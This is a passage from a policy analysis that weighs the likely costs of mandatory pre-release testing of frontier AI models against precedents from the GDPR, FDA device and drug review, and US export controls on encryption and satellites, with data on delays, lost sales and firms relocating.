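In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies worldwide by how much they depended on European markets. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales didn't, which suggests the law hurt them by raising costs rather than by driving away customers. This is consistent with the cloud data. If a software firm keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a 0.62% rise in costs that it can't pass on to customers reduces its profit by about 2.5%.

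An early version of the same research had much larger figures. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the average company affected by the GDPR had lost 8.1% of its profits and 2.2% of its sales. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* describes a sample of firms from every sector in 61 countries, so the early average isn't directly comparable with the later figure for technology firms. Still, the published estimate for the sector most dependent on data is about a quarter of the early 8.1% figure.

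### Did the effects last?

Some of the GDPR's measured effects faded quickly. By December 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before the GDPR, and overall concentration was back within 1% of its starting level. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was the main exception, with 6% fewer vendors per site and 6% higher concentration. The fall in venture deals was also larger in the first six months than in the next six.

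The recovery in vendors may reflect the level of enforcement more than the cost of complying. European regulators criticized the industry's practices but didn't fine anyone in it until the end of 2020. Many websites seem to have cut vendors because they feared the deadline, then added them back when no fines followed. If regulators had fined websites early, concentration might have stayed higher. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, so a return to the old level could hide a small lasting loss.

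Other effects lasted or grew. The gap in data storage between European and American firms doubled from 13% in the first year to 26% in the second. New apps on Google Play were still scarce in 2020, at about 60,000 a quarter, although Google's own policies might partly explain that.

These studies also provide little evidence about the privacy people gained, which was the purpose of the law. Janßen and colleagues did try to estimate that gain. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterward. Earlier research suggested that avoiding one such permission was worth between $0.25 and $2.50 a year to a user. Someone with 45 apps would therefore gain between $1.13 and $11.25 a year, compared with an estimated loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps to choose from.

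That comparison makes the law look worse than the evidence justifies. The economists had little confidence in the dollar value of the loss, and using their 17.5% estimate instead of 32% would reduce it to about $16. Counting permissions also leaves out most of what the GDPR does, including the right to have data deleted and the duty to report breaches. Some companies may also have benefited. Demirer and colleagues cite one study in which the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers, and another in which companies could target their marketing better.

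### A rule for millions of firms and a rule for a few

The GDPR covers almost every firm that handles Europeans' data, from restaurants to Google, while a testing mandate with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a few dozen developers at most in the next few years. If 148 models pass that threshold by the end of 2028, the top of Kumar and Manning's forecast, testing them all at an estimated $5 million each would cost $740 million. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of what the GDPR costs European firms in a single year is more than 20 times that, even though it excludes fixed costs.

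The GDPR limits the use of personal data, a basic input, so it changes how firms build products and earn money every day. In the survey of German developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A testing mandate adds a step before release and changes the product only if the developer has to add safeguards to pass. The 26% fall in venture deals and the 47% fall in new apps are poor forecasts of the effects of a testing mandate that exempts startups.

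The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses are a closer parallel to the GDPR, since they will impose fixed costs on small software companies as well as large ones. A testing mandate would also start to resemble the GDPR if cheaper computing brought ordinary startups over the mandate's threshold.

A high threshold wouldn't remove every advantage for large developers, because customers could still prefer models that have passed an official test. Websites seem to have kept Google partly because it felt safer, and a hospital choosing an AI model might reason the same way. A startup below the threshold would not have to pay for a test, but it might lose the sale without one. Public funding for small developers' tests would help here too, if those developers could volunteer to be tested.

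Uncertainty about a testing mandate could also hurt firms that the mandate doesn't cover. After the GDPR, foreign investors pulled back from European startups more than other investors did, probably because they found it hardest to judge how regulators would apply the law. Investors in AI startups would have similar trouble if a testing mandate used a secret benchmark or a vague definition of a new model. A government could remove much of that uncertainty at little cost by setting a fixed threshold and publishing the test criteria.

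Johnson and colleagues found that websites with only a small share of European users cut more vendors than those with mostly European users. They suspect this is because the GDPR bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, so a site could risk a large penalty for the sake of a few visitors. The AI Act sets its maximum fines the same way, so a developer with few European customers might withhold a model from Europe instead of testing it to the EU's standards, even if the tests were cheap.

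## US medical device and drug review: what waiting for approval costs

Unlike the GDPR, US drug and device rules can provide evidence about the effects of making companies wait for approval. A company may not sell a new drug or high-risk medical device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its tests, and economists have studied for decades how this requirement affects innovation and safety.

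### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally only have to register their facilities. For most Class II devices, the company files a 510(k) to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The riskiest devices and markedly new ones fall into Class III and need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

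The times in the table come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). They cover applications from fiscal year 2023, the latest year for which the agency has finished its decisions, and exclude four premarket applications that went to an outside panel. The costs are averages from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, cited in Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025). The consultancy Emergo by UL counted the authorized devices.

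| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to the company | $24 million | $75 million |
| FDA's review time | 75 days | 169 days |
| Company's time answering questions | 66 days | 129 days |
| Total time to a decision | 141 days | 298 days |
| Devices authorized in 2025 | 3,238 | 41 |

The FDA aims to decide most premarket approval applications within 180 days and 510(k) submissions within 90, and it nearly always does. But it doesn't count the days it spends waiting for the company to answer questions, so a review with a 180-day limit takes almost ten months. A 30-day limit on AI testing could stretch in the same way unless the law counted every calendar day.

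The ten-month figure understates the wait for approval because the FDA counts "not approvable" as a decision, and 14 of the 69 premarket applications in the table received that decision. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the 23 devices approved by this route in the first half of 2026 had waited nearly 599 days on average, up from about 402 a year earlier, though a few extreme cases raised the average. The FDA also cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025, and its remaining device staff have been struggling with heavy workloads.

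For the newest devices, testing takes much longer than review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main clinical trials for 27 devices addressing an unmet medical need lasted a median of three years. A trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether an implant fails. AI tests don't require following patients, which is one reason they take weeks.

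### The price of going first

A regulator may take longer to approve a kind of product it has never seen before. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in review than the ones that followed. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that going first was an advantage. The delay for devices used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

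Stern found that uncertainty about what an application for a new kind of device should contain contributed more to the delay than the novelty of the technology, which explained little of it. Once the FDA published formal guidance, later entrants were approved about 40% faster.

Small firms seem to have responded by letting others enter the market first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among later entrants. The wait probably explains only part of this gap, because constrained firms may also have lacked the money to develop a wholly new device, regardless of the FDA. But a long review is especially hard on a company with one product and no sales. If it spends $1 million a month, it must raise another $7.2 million to cover an extra 7.2 months before it can earn anything.

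Frontier AI developers have much more money than device startups, so a similar delay is less likely to stop them from going first. Stern's result on guidance is more useful for AI, because a developer whose model reaches a new level of ability will always be a pioneer, and there is still no agreed test for risks such as loss of control. An agency could avoid much of the extra delay by publishing its methods before it begins enforcing them.

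### What lighter rules did for older devices

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class after years of experience with it. Rogers used these moves to measure the effects of regulation by comparing patents, new companies, prices and injuries for each type that moved with those for similar types that did not.

| Outcome | Class III to II (510(k) instead of full approval) | Class II to I (mostly registration) |
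|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | 600% more | 72% more |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, possibly more hospitalizations | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalizations |

Some of these large percentage effects start from tiny numbers. Before the change, a typical Class III device type attracted one new firm per decade, so a 600% increase means seven per decade. Only 12 device types made that change on the FDA's own initiative. The estimated fall in prices is also less certain than it looks. Rogers used an AI model to match devices with medical procedures, and when he used human coders' matches instead, the fall was only about 14%.

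The gains went mostly to newcomers. After device types moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. Rogers also checked whether the new entrants were subsidiaries of big companies, and only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was. This evidence that approval rules keep small firms out is stronger than the evidence from the GDPR studies, because the FDA rule itself was a barrier to selling anything.

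But companies still had to file a 510(k) after the first kind of move. Most of the extra innovation therefore came from replacing a $75 million review with a $24 million one, so it doesn't show what would happen if the government stopped reviewing devices altogether.

Injuries surprisingly fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, which Rogers credits to lawsuits. A company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its FDA clearance, and it lost that defense when the device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved safety the most. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defense to lose, and safety didn't change. The evidence on the riskier devices is weaker. Fiedler, a Brookings economist, called those injury results mixed and somewhat noisy in *Comments on "Regulating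 the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper.

Liability would be a poor substitute for testing frontier AI. It works only if the victims can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay, and a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would cost more than any developer owns.

The FDA had chosen device types it already considered relatively safe, and Rogers found that moving them to a lower class had better results the longer they had been on the market. He estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II stops making injuries more severe once the type has been on the market for about 30 years, and that a move from Class II to I does so after 63 years. Both estimates are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to a small number of cases. Still, they support relaxing the rules for well-understood products, and nobody has even five years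 of experience with the latest AI models.

### Paying for faster drug reviews

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. The average approval time has since fallen from 34 months to 16, according to PharmaTimes' *Safety fears over faster US drug approvals*.

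Congress achieved this mainly by paying for more reviewers, and companies still had to run clinical trials. The same approach could work for CAISI, which is small for the job many bills would give it. Fees have side effects, though. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had a smaller share of its money left for other work and that its reviewers had more to do and less training.

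Device companies pay FDA user fees, but the fees don't guarantee a fast review. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that premarket applications from fiscal 2023 took an average of 302 days, against a goal of 290. MedTech Dive reports that the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 sets a similar goal of 285 days.

The FDA's review deadlines may have made some drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues studied approvals from 1993 to 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the last two months before its deadline as at any other time. There was no such pattern in the four decades before 1992. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter said companies were two to three times more likely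 to withdraw these last-minute drugs for safety reasons. The drugs were also two to seven times more likely to get the FDA's most serious type of warning.

The FDA disputed this with its own statistics, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Difficult applications could also explain part of the pattern, since they may be riskier and more likely to come close to a deadline. But deadlines clearly affect when officials decide. Almost 80% of the premarket device applications in the first table got a decision between day 171 and day 180.

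OpenAI's proposal would put CAISI under even more pressure than the FDA, because a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline. A CAISI evaluator with a worrying but unfinished result would have to make a recommendation quickly or let the developer release the model without one.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) concluded that faster drug review saved more years of life than it lost. It estimated that getting drugs sooner saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

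The painkiller Vioxx alone makes that upper limit look much too low. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after it was found to cause heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, the total loss was between 620,000 and 990,000 years, at least twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster review.

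Another FDA official objected that the estimate of these deaths came from a mathematical model. A slower review also might not have kept Vioxx off the market, so the fee program may not be to blame. But the example shows how the harm from one rare mistake can outweigh the benefits of many good decisions. This matters even more for AI testing, whose main purpose is to prevent rare disasters. A study of a testing mandate over ten years without a disaster would measure the costs and almost none of the benefits.

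### Launching in Europe first

The evidence that mandatory review pushes activity abroad is stronger for medical devices than it is so far for AI. For years, companies sold many new devices in Europe before the United States. The private organizations that certified devices in Europe generally required less clinical evidence than the FDA did. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, argued that American rules were also driving pioneering research to Europe.

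Rogers's data support the claim about sales. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, applications jumped immediately, while patents rose only gradually. One likely reason is that companies could now afford to bring over devices that were already on sale in Europe but unavailable to American patients.

It is much harder to show that research moved abroad. A company in Minnesota can launch in Germany without moving its laboratory. Of the 20 new spinal-implant makers that Rogers checked, 80% were American.

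In May 2021 Europe began applying a much stricter Medical Device Regulation, partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Manufacturers have since reported prioritizing American launches, which suggests that where they launch first depends heavily on which regulator is easier to satisfy. But according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the evidence that the new rules reduced innovation came mostly from companies' own accounts until recently. Small software companies seem to have particular trouble. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes startups that lacked the knowledge to enter the market and had to pay for new expertise.

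The 2026 review also describes an economic model of how longer assessments discourage development. A patent's term starts when the company applies for it, so each month of assessment removes a month of protected sales. Europe can extend patents to make up for this for drugs, but not for devices. In the model, a three-year extension for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that a government can compensate companies for a wait instead of shortening it.

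If a company launches an AI model abroad first, a hacker in Munich can use it to attack a hospital in Boston. Device regulators don't have this problem, because an unsafe implant in Munich can't hurt a patient in Boston. To protect Americans, a US hold on new models would have to stop American developers from releasing them anywhere. The hold would then depend on where the developer is based, and that kind of rule is the most likely to make companies move.

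### When approval helps sales

The economist Peltzman argued in 1973 that strict drug review raises costs and discourages innovation. Carpenter and others have since argued that such review can also create demand, because patients and doctors can't judge a new product for themselves and may refuse to use it unless somebody they trust has checked it.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. They compared the American and European markets when Europe required less testing, then built a model that weighed what doctors learned from tests against the higher costs and later arrival of new stents. They found that American requirements were about right and that Europe would have gained from more testing. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the possible European gain at 20% and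 found that without any information from required tests, the risk would have shut down the market. These results depend on the model and cover one type of device, but they are good evidence that a strict rule can leave buyers better off even after counting the delay.

Review has also prevented disasters. In 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. While the company was trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad traced thousands of severe birth defects to the drug, and it never went on general sale in the United States.

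Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide at the FDA worked partly because other countries were using the drug and discovering the harm. But if nobody outside the company has an AI model, delaying its release reveals nothing unless somebody uses the time to test it.

The effect on demand will probably be weaker for AI too, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities. A patient wants to know whether a stent is safe because it is going into her own artery. A law firm choosing an AI model wants to know whether it makes mistakes in contracts, and can learn much of that by trying it. Whether the model could help a stranger make a virus has little effect on the firm's work, so the firm may not pay extra for a model that passed a test for this. It might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards interfere with its work.

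This weakens the argument that testing pays for itself, but it strengthens the argument for making it mandatory. Even without a law, customers have some reason to demand safe stents, but they have much less reason to demand protection for strangers.

### Shorter product lives and constant updates

FDA timetables would be far too slow for AI, because a wait that a device maker can survive could make a model obsolete. If a developer replaced its best model every six months, a review as long as the average 510(k) would use up more than three-quarters of that time, and one as long as the average premarket approval would outlast it. The 30 days in Trump's order would take about a sixth of the six months, close to the share of their head start that pioneering device makers lost in Stern's study.

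Updates are the more difficult problem. If a device has premarket approval, the company has to file a supplement when it makes a significant change to the software. The FDA aims to decide on these in 180 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. Minor changes can go through a 90-day process. In 2025 the agency approved 2,210 supplements, about 54 for every new premarket approval. An AI regulator that required a new application for every change would soon spend most of its time on updates.

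Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a device maker's plan for future changes in advance, so the maker can then make those changes without a new application. This partly solves the problem of waiting for approval, and it suits AI software. The agency has authorized more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices so far. An AI testing law could similarly let developers fix bugs and strengthen safeguards without new tests, but require new tests when a model's abilities exceed an agreed limit.

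AI testing rules could borrow another shortcut from the 510(k) by letting a developer show that its new model is no more capable than one already tested. But the Institute of Medicine has criticized the 510(k) as insufficient to ensure safety, and many small changes can add up to a very different product. The shortcut also wouldn't work for a model with abilities no earlier model had.

A company can change or withdraw an AI model on its own servers within hours, while a surgeon may have to operate again to remove a faulty implant. Regulators can therefore rely more on monitoring after release for hosted models than for implants. This does not apply to open-weight models, which are at least as hard to recall as implants.

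## US export controls on encryption and satellites: when business moved abroad

Device makers often launched in Europe first, but there is little sign that they moved their laboratories there. People who fear that a testing mandate would drive AI developers out of the United States can point to two other precedents, the export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and on commercial satellites from 1999. Both were national security rules, and in both cases foreign competitors won customers while American companies waited for licenses. The companies could still sell freely at home, so these cases involve holds on foreign sales, not testing.

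### Encryption that was strong at home and weak abroad

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard at the time, has 65,536 times as many.

Until late 1996 the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies generally needed a State Department license to export them. The aim was to keep strong encryption away from people whose messages American intelligence agencies wanted to read. But 40 bits soon became too weak for ordinary business. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996)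 reports that a researcher in France broke a 40-bit message in eight days in 1995, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. An MIT student did the same a few months later with one $83,000 machine.

American information technology companies made about half their sales to foreign customers, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the version with weak encryption everywhere. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but more Americans had the weak version because they could download it. The export rule made Americans less secure too, although it did not limit what they could buy.

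A company could apply to export something stronger, but it couldn't predict the answer. Officials sometimes refused for classified reasons, and no independent body heard appeals. The National Security Agency usually decided within a few weeks of a formal application, but that didn't include the negotiations beforehand. One American company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts said approval would be a formality, but more than a year later it was still waiting. Small companies, which had no legal staff, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

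### What foreign competitors gained

By May 1999 there were 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, up from 656 in December 1997, according to Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. At least 167 used algorithms that allowed keys longer than 56 bits. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey, and two of the researchers worked for an American security software company. The researchers published the full list of products, though, so anyone could check the count.

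The number of products is a poor guide to how many people bought them. When the National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products in 1996, it found serious flaws, such as a British product that accepted a key of one character. Another government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Most businesses wanted encryption as a feature of an email program or a spreadsheet, and American companies still dominated the market for those programs. By 1999 Hoffman and colleagues considered foreign and American encryption products about equal in quality.

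Brokat, a German company, probably gained the most from the rule. It opened in Stuttgart in 1994 and sold banks software that added strong encryption to the browsers Netscape and Microsoft were allowed to export, which had only weak encryption. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, according to a US government advisory committee. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so American companies lost sales of the whole product because of a restriction on one feature.

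The American companies PGP, RSA and Sun responded to the controls by buying foreign expertise and keeping it abroad, so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. This is fairly good evidence that a security rule can move development work, but nobody seems to have counted the jobs involved. Hoffman and colleagues didn't think the United States was losing the technology, because skilled people already worked on it in many countries. Foreign teams submitted ten of the 15 candidates for the US government's next encryption standard. The growth of the internet would have created many foreign security companies even without the US controls.

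### A range of estimates too wide to use

Industry groups published very large estimates of the damage. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, produced the highest five-year total. Gillogly (1998) reported the institute's low figure in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, and McCullagh (1998) reported its high figure in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*. The National Research Council collected the other estimates.

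| Organization | What it estimated | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
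| Economic Strategy Institute | Losses over five years from 1998 | $35–96 billion |

The first three organizations represented companies that wanted the controls lifted. The institute's lead author said his was the first systematic estimate from outside the industry, but it wasn't obviously more reliable. The institute's high figure averaged $19 billion a year. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000) reports a likely loss of $21 billion to $27 billion in sales in 1995 from all US export controls on civilian goods with military uses, which had about 2,500 entries. Even allowing for the growth of the internet, it is hard to believe that encryption accounted for so much.

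The National Research Council gave up on estimating total lost sales. It couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because a "lost sale" is hard to define. A foreign bank that never contacted an American supplier, for example, might have been avoiding the license process or might have thought the price too high.

Lost sales also overstate the harm to the country, because the people and money behind them can shift to other productive uses. Elwell suggests that the economy loses 5% to 35% of the value of the lost exports, so losing $19 billion in sales would cost the United States $1 billion to $7 billion. But the full $19 billion is more relevant to a contest for leadership, since the foreign competitor gets the revenue and the experience.

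The government relaxed the rule in stages. In late 1996 it moved most encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they planned to add a way to recover the keys. Foreign competitors then advertised that their products had no back doors. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits, but it still reviewed products before sale and began requiring reports after export, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It also kept control over exports of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. American companies continued to lead the world software market under these rules, so they could apparently tolerate a review before sale once they could expect to pass it.

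### Satellites as munitions

Commercial satellites had been on the munitions list for most of the period since 1976, and the government moved them to the Commerce Department's easier licensing system in 1996. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and the Defense Department concluded that their report had probably led China to the fault. Congress responded by putting satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999.

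After that, an American manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer, to arrange insurance in London and to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site. Officials denied less than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). But approving the agreements that companies needed for technical discussions took more than three months on average. The 202 companies and business units surveyed reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those four years, mainly because of the wait.

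Those lost sales averaged $588 million a year, 12 times the $49 million that companies spent on compliance. If companies keep 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, the lost profit was still more than twice the compliance bill. Waiting cost more than paperwork, as it probably did for Chinese chatbots. Small suppliers had the highest compliance costs relative to foreign sales, at almost 8% for makers of simple parts compared with 1% for the main contractors.

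European satellite makers took advantage of the US controls. From 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel marketed satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", meaning that they were not subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules for munitions exports. Customers could launch these satellites on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Arabsat and Telesat Canada, which had been buying from American companies, gave contracts to the European company Astrium because they feared delays or were tired of the bureaucracy.

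Component makers lost business too. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), one American supplier described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Another complained that European customers had asked local firms to design copies of its products, and that the copies then competed with it in the United States. In all, 128 organizations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors.

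Many American companies lost customers because of the controls, but only 19 of the 3,780 organizations in the survey said that the controls had led them to move production or research abroad. Most of the 19 had set up a separate foreign facility, such as a factory in France, to handle foreign business.

### Why the American share fell and recovered

The fall in the US share of satellite manufacturing became the main evidence against the controls, but it looks less convincing over a longer period. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), and New Space Economy.

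| Launched in | US share of manufacturing revenue | Department that licensed exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 63% | Commerce |
| 2002–2005 | 41% | State, as munitions |
| 2013 | 69% | State, as munitions |
| 2024 | 69% | Commerce |

Hoffner points out that the American share had recovered fully before the government relaxed the rule. The timing of the initial decline also fits the rule poorly. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, two or more years after the order, so many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were ordered under the earlier munitions controls. The first revenue from an ITAR-free satellite came in April 2005, after the American share had already fallen.

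The telecommunications slump explains part of the fall. It hurt American manufacturers more than their foreign competitors because they had been building large groups of satellites for companies such as Iridium and Globalstar, both of which went bankrupt. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share had fallen by 20% for all commercial communications satellites but by only 10% for those in high geostationary orbit, which excludes the Iridium and Globalstar satellites. That suggests the end of this building boom caused about half the decline.

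European satellite makers also improved for reasons other than US export controls. European governments invested directly in these companies, which introduced three new basic designs in five years while American companies introduced none. The controls may have encouraged this spending, since American companies claimed the European Space Agency was paying for substitutes for American parts. But European governments were also building their own navigation satellites and wanted a space industry regardless of US policy.

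Worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue was about $40 billion from 2003 to 2006, so the $2.35 billion in lost sales might account for roughly 6 of the 22 percentage points of market share that the US lost. The effect could be larger, because the survey left out contracts that companies never tried to win. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated losses of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is nearly $2 billion a year in a market of about $10 billion, which would make the controls responsible for almost the whole fall. The association's estimate is too high, given the slump and Europe's investment.

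In November 2014 the government returned control over exports of most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department. Many exports to close allies no longer needed a license, but the ban on sales to China stayed. By then ITAR-free satellites had almost disappeared. Alcatel's successor had abandoned them by 2013, and investigators found that its best-selling model had contained unlicensed American parts all along.

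Europe later lost its advantage. Its share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 6% in 2024, according to SatNews (2026). SpaceX's mass production of satellites strengthened the American position far more than the reform did. But SpaceX's success didn't reverse earlier losses, such as the Telesat contract in the early 2000s, and some small suppliers left the space business for good.

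### What made customers leave

Customers switched to foreign suppliers only where those suppliers offered a good substitute. Banks could buy Brokat's software and satellite operators could buy from Alcatel or Astrium, but Microsoft's office programs had no good foreign rival, so their weak encryption hurt sales less. Frontier AI is closer to the satellite market, since open-weight models about four months behind the frontier are good enough for many uses.

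Slow and unpredictable licensing did as much harm as refusals. An operator spending $200 million to $500 million on a satellite may choose a slightly worse one with a reliable delivery date. AI developers face some of the same uncertainty because the benchmark behind Trump's order is classified, as were some of the reasons for refusing encryption licenses.

AI customers can also return more easily than satellite buyers could. A satellite may operate for 15 years, while a company that buys access to a model can often switch suppliers in days. A developer should therefore lose less long-term business from a short hold than satellite makers lost from licensing. The risk of lasting losses is greater with customers who build a model deep into their own systems. The National Research Council described the same problem with office software, which companies rarely replaced once their staff and files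 depended on it.

### Where a product is made and where it is sold

The export controls depended on where a product was made. An American company needed a license to sell strong encryption in Germany, while a German company could sell the same product in both Germany and the United States. Check Point, an Israeli security company, earned 45% of its revenue from American customers in early 1999. A company could therefore avoid the controls by moving work abroad, without losing access to any market.

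A rule on market access, such as the EU AI Act, applies to everyone who sells in the market it covers, so a developer that moves abroad must still comply unless it also stops selling there. The table shows which sales each kind of rule would restrict.

| Type of US rule | American developer, US sales | American developer, foreign sales | Foreign developer, US sales | Foreign developer, sales elsewhere |
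|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | No | Yes | No | No |
| Market access | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hold on all releases by American developers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Market access plus a hold on American developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The directive on Fable 5 was an export control. A testing hold on every model American developers release would hurt them more than the 1990s rules did, because foreign competitors could launch first even in the American market. But a rule that required testing only for models released in the United States would leave a security gap, because someone abroad could use an untested American model to attack American computers.

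Combining a market-access rule with a hold on American developers closes that gap and leaves only a moderate reason to move. A developer that left would still have to wait before selling to Americans, so it would gain only earlier sales abroad. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, half of it foreign, and 23% of sales from its newest model, a 30-day wait would cost at most about $470 million in foreign revenue per release.

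### Could a frontier developer move?

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. That warning concerned a move within one country, which is relatively easy. Moving frontier training abroad takes far more equipment than an encryption company needed. To finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100 chips and 45 megawatts of power. A $1 billion run would need about seven times as many chips and seven times as much power.

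Few places outside the United States have that much spare computing power, and building more takes years and a lot of money. The American government also controls exports of advanced chips, so it could make moving abroad harder by refusing to license them. Encryption companies could move more easily because they needed only programmers and ordinary computers, which they could find in almost any rich country.

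Even a developer that relies on large data centers could rent computers abroad for one training run, or set up a foreign subsidiary to own the model, while keeping most of its researchers in California. PGP, RSA and Sun did something similar by leaving their foreign teams in place. A law that depended only on where training happened would encourage this, so lawmakers would do better to cover any model controlled by an American company or offered to American customers.

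If the compute threshold for testing were 10^25 FLOP, a developer could reach it with only about 3,200 chips running for 90 days, which it could rent in many countries. A threshold that low would therefore cover the companies that could most easily leave, as well as those least able to afford the tests.

Market access rules would be as hard to enforce against Chinese open-weight developers as SB 1047 would have been. The government could still stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, and large businesses would probably comply, but individuals could keep downloading the weights.

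No American rule can cover a foreign developer's sales in other countries (the last column of the table). During the Cold War, the United States addressed this through an agreement with its allies to impose similar export restrictions, so their companies gained little from American controls. The allies let the agreement lapse in the 1990s, partly because they no longer wanted to bear the cost, and American exporters then complained more about unfair competition. A common testing rule with Europe and Britain would remove most of the reason to move a laboratory to Paris or London, but a Chinese developer could still sell to a bank in Brazil while an American model was waiting for approval.
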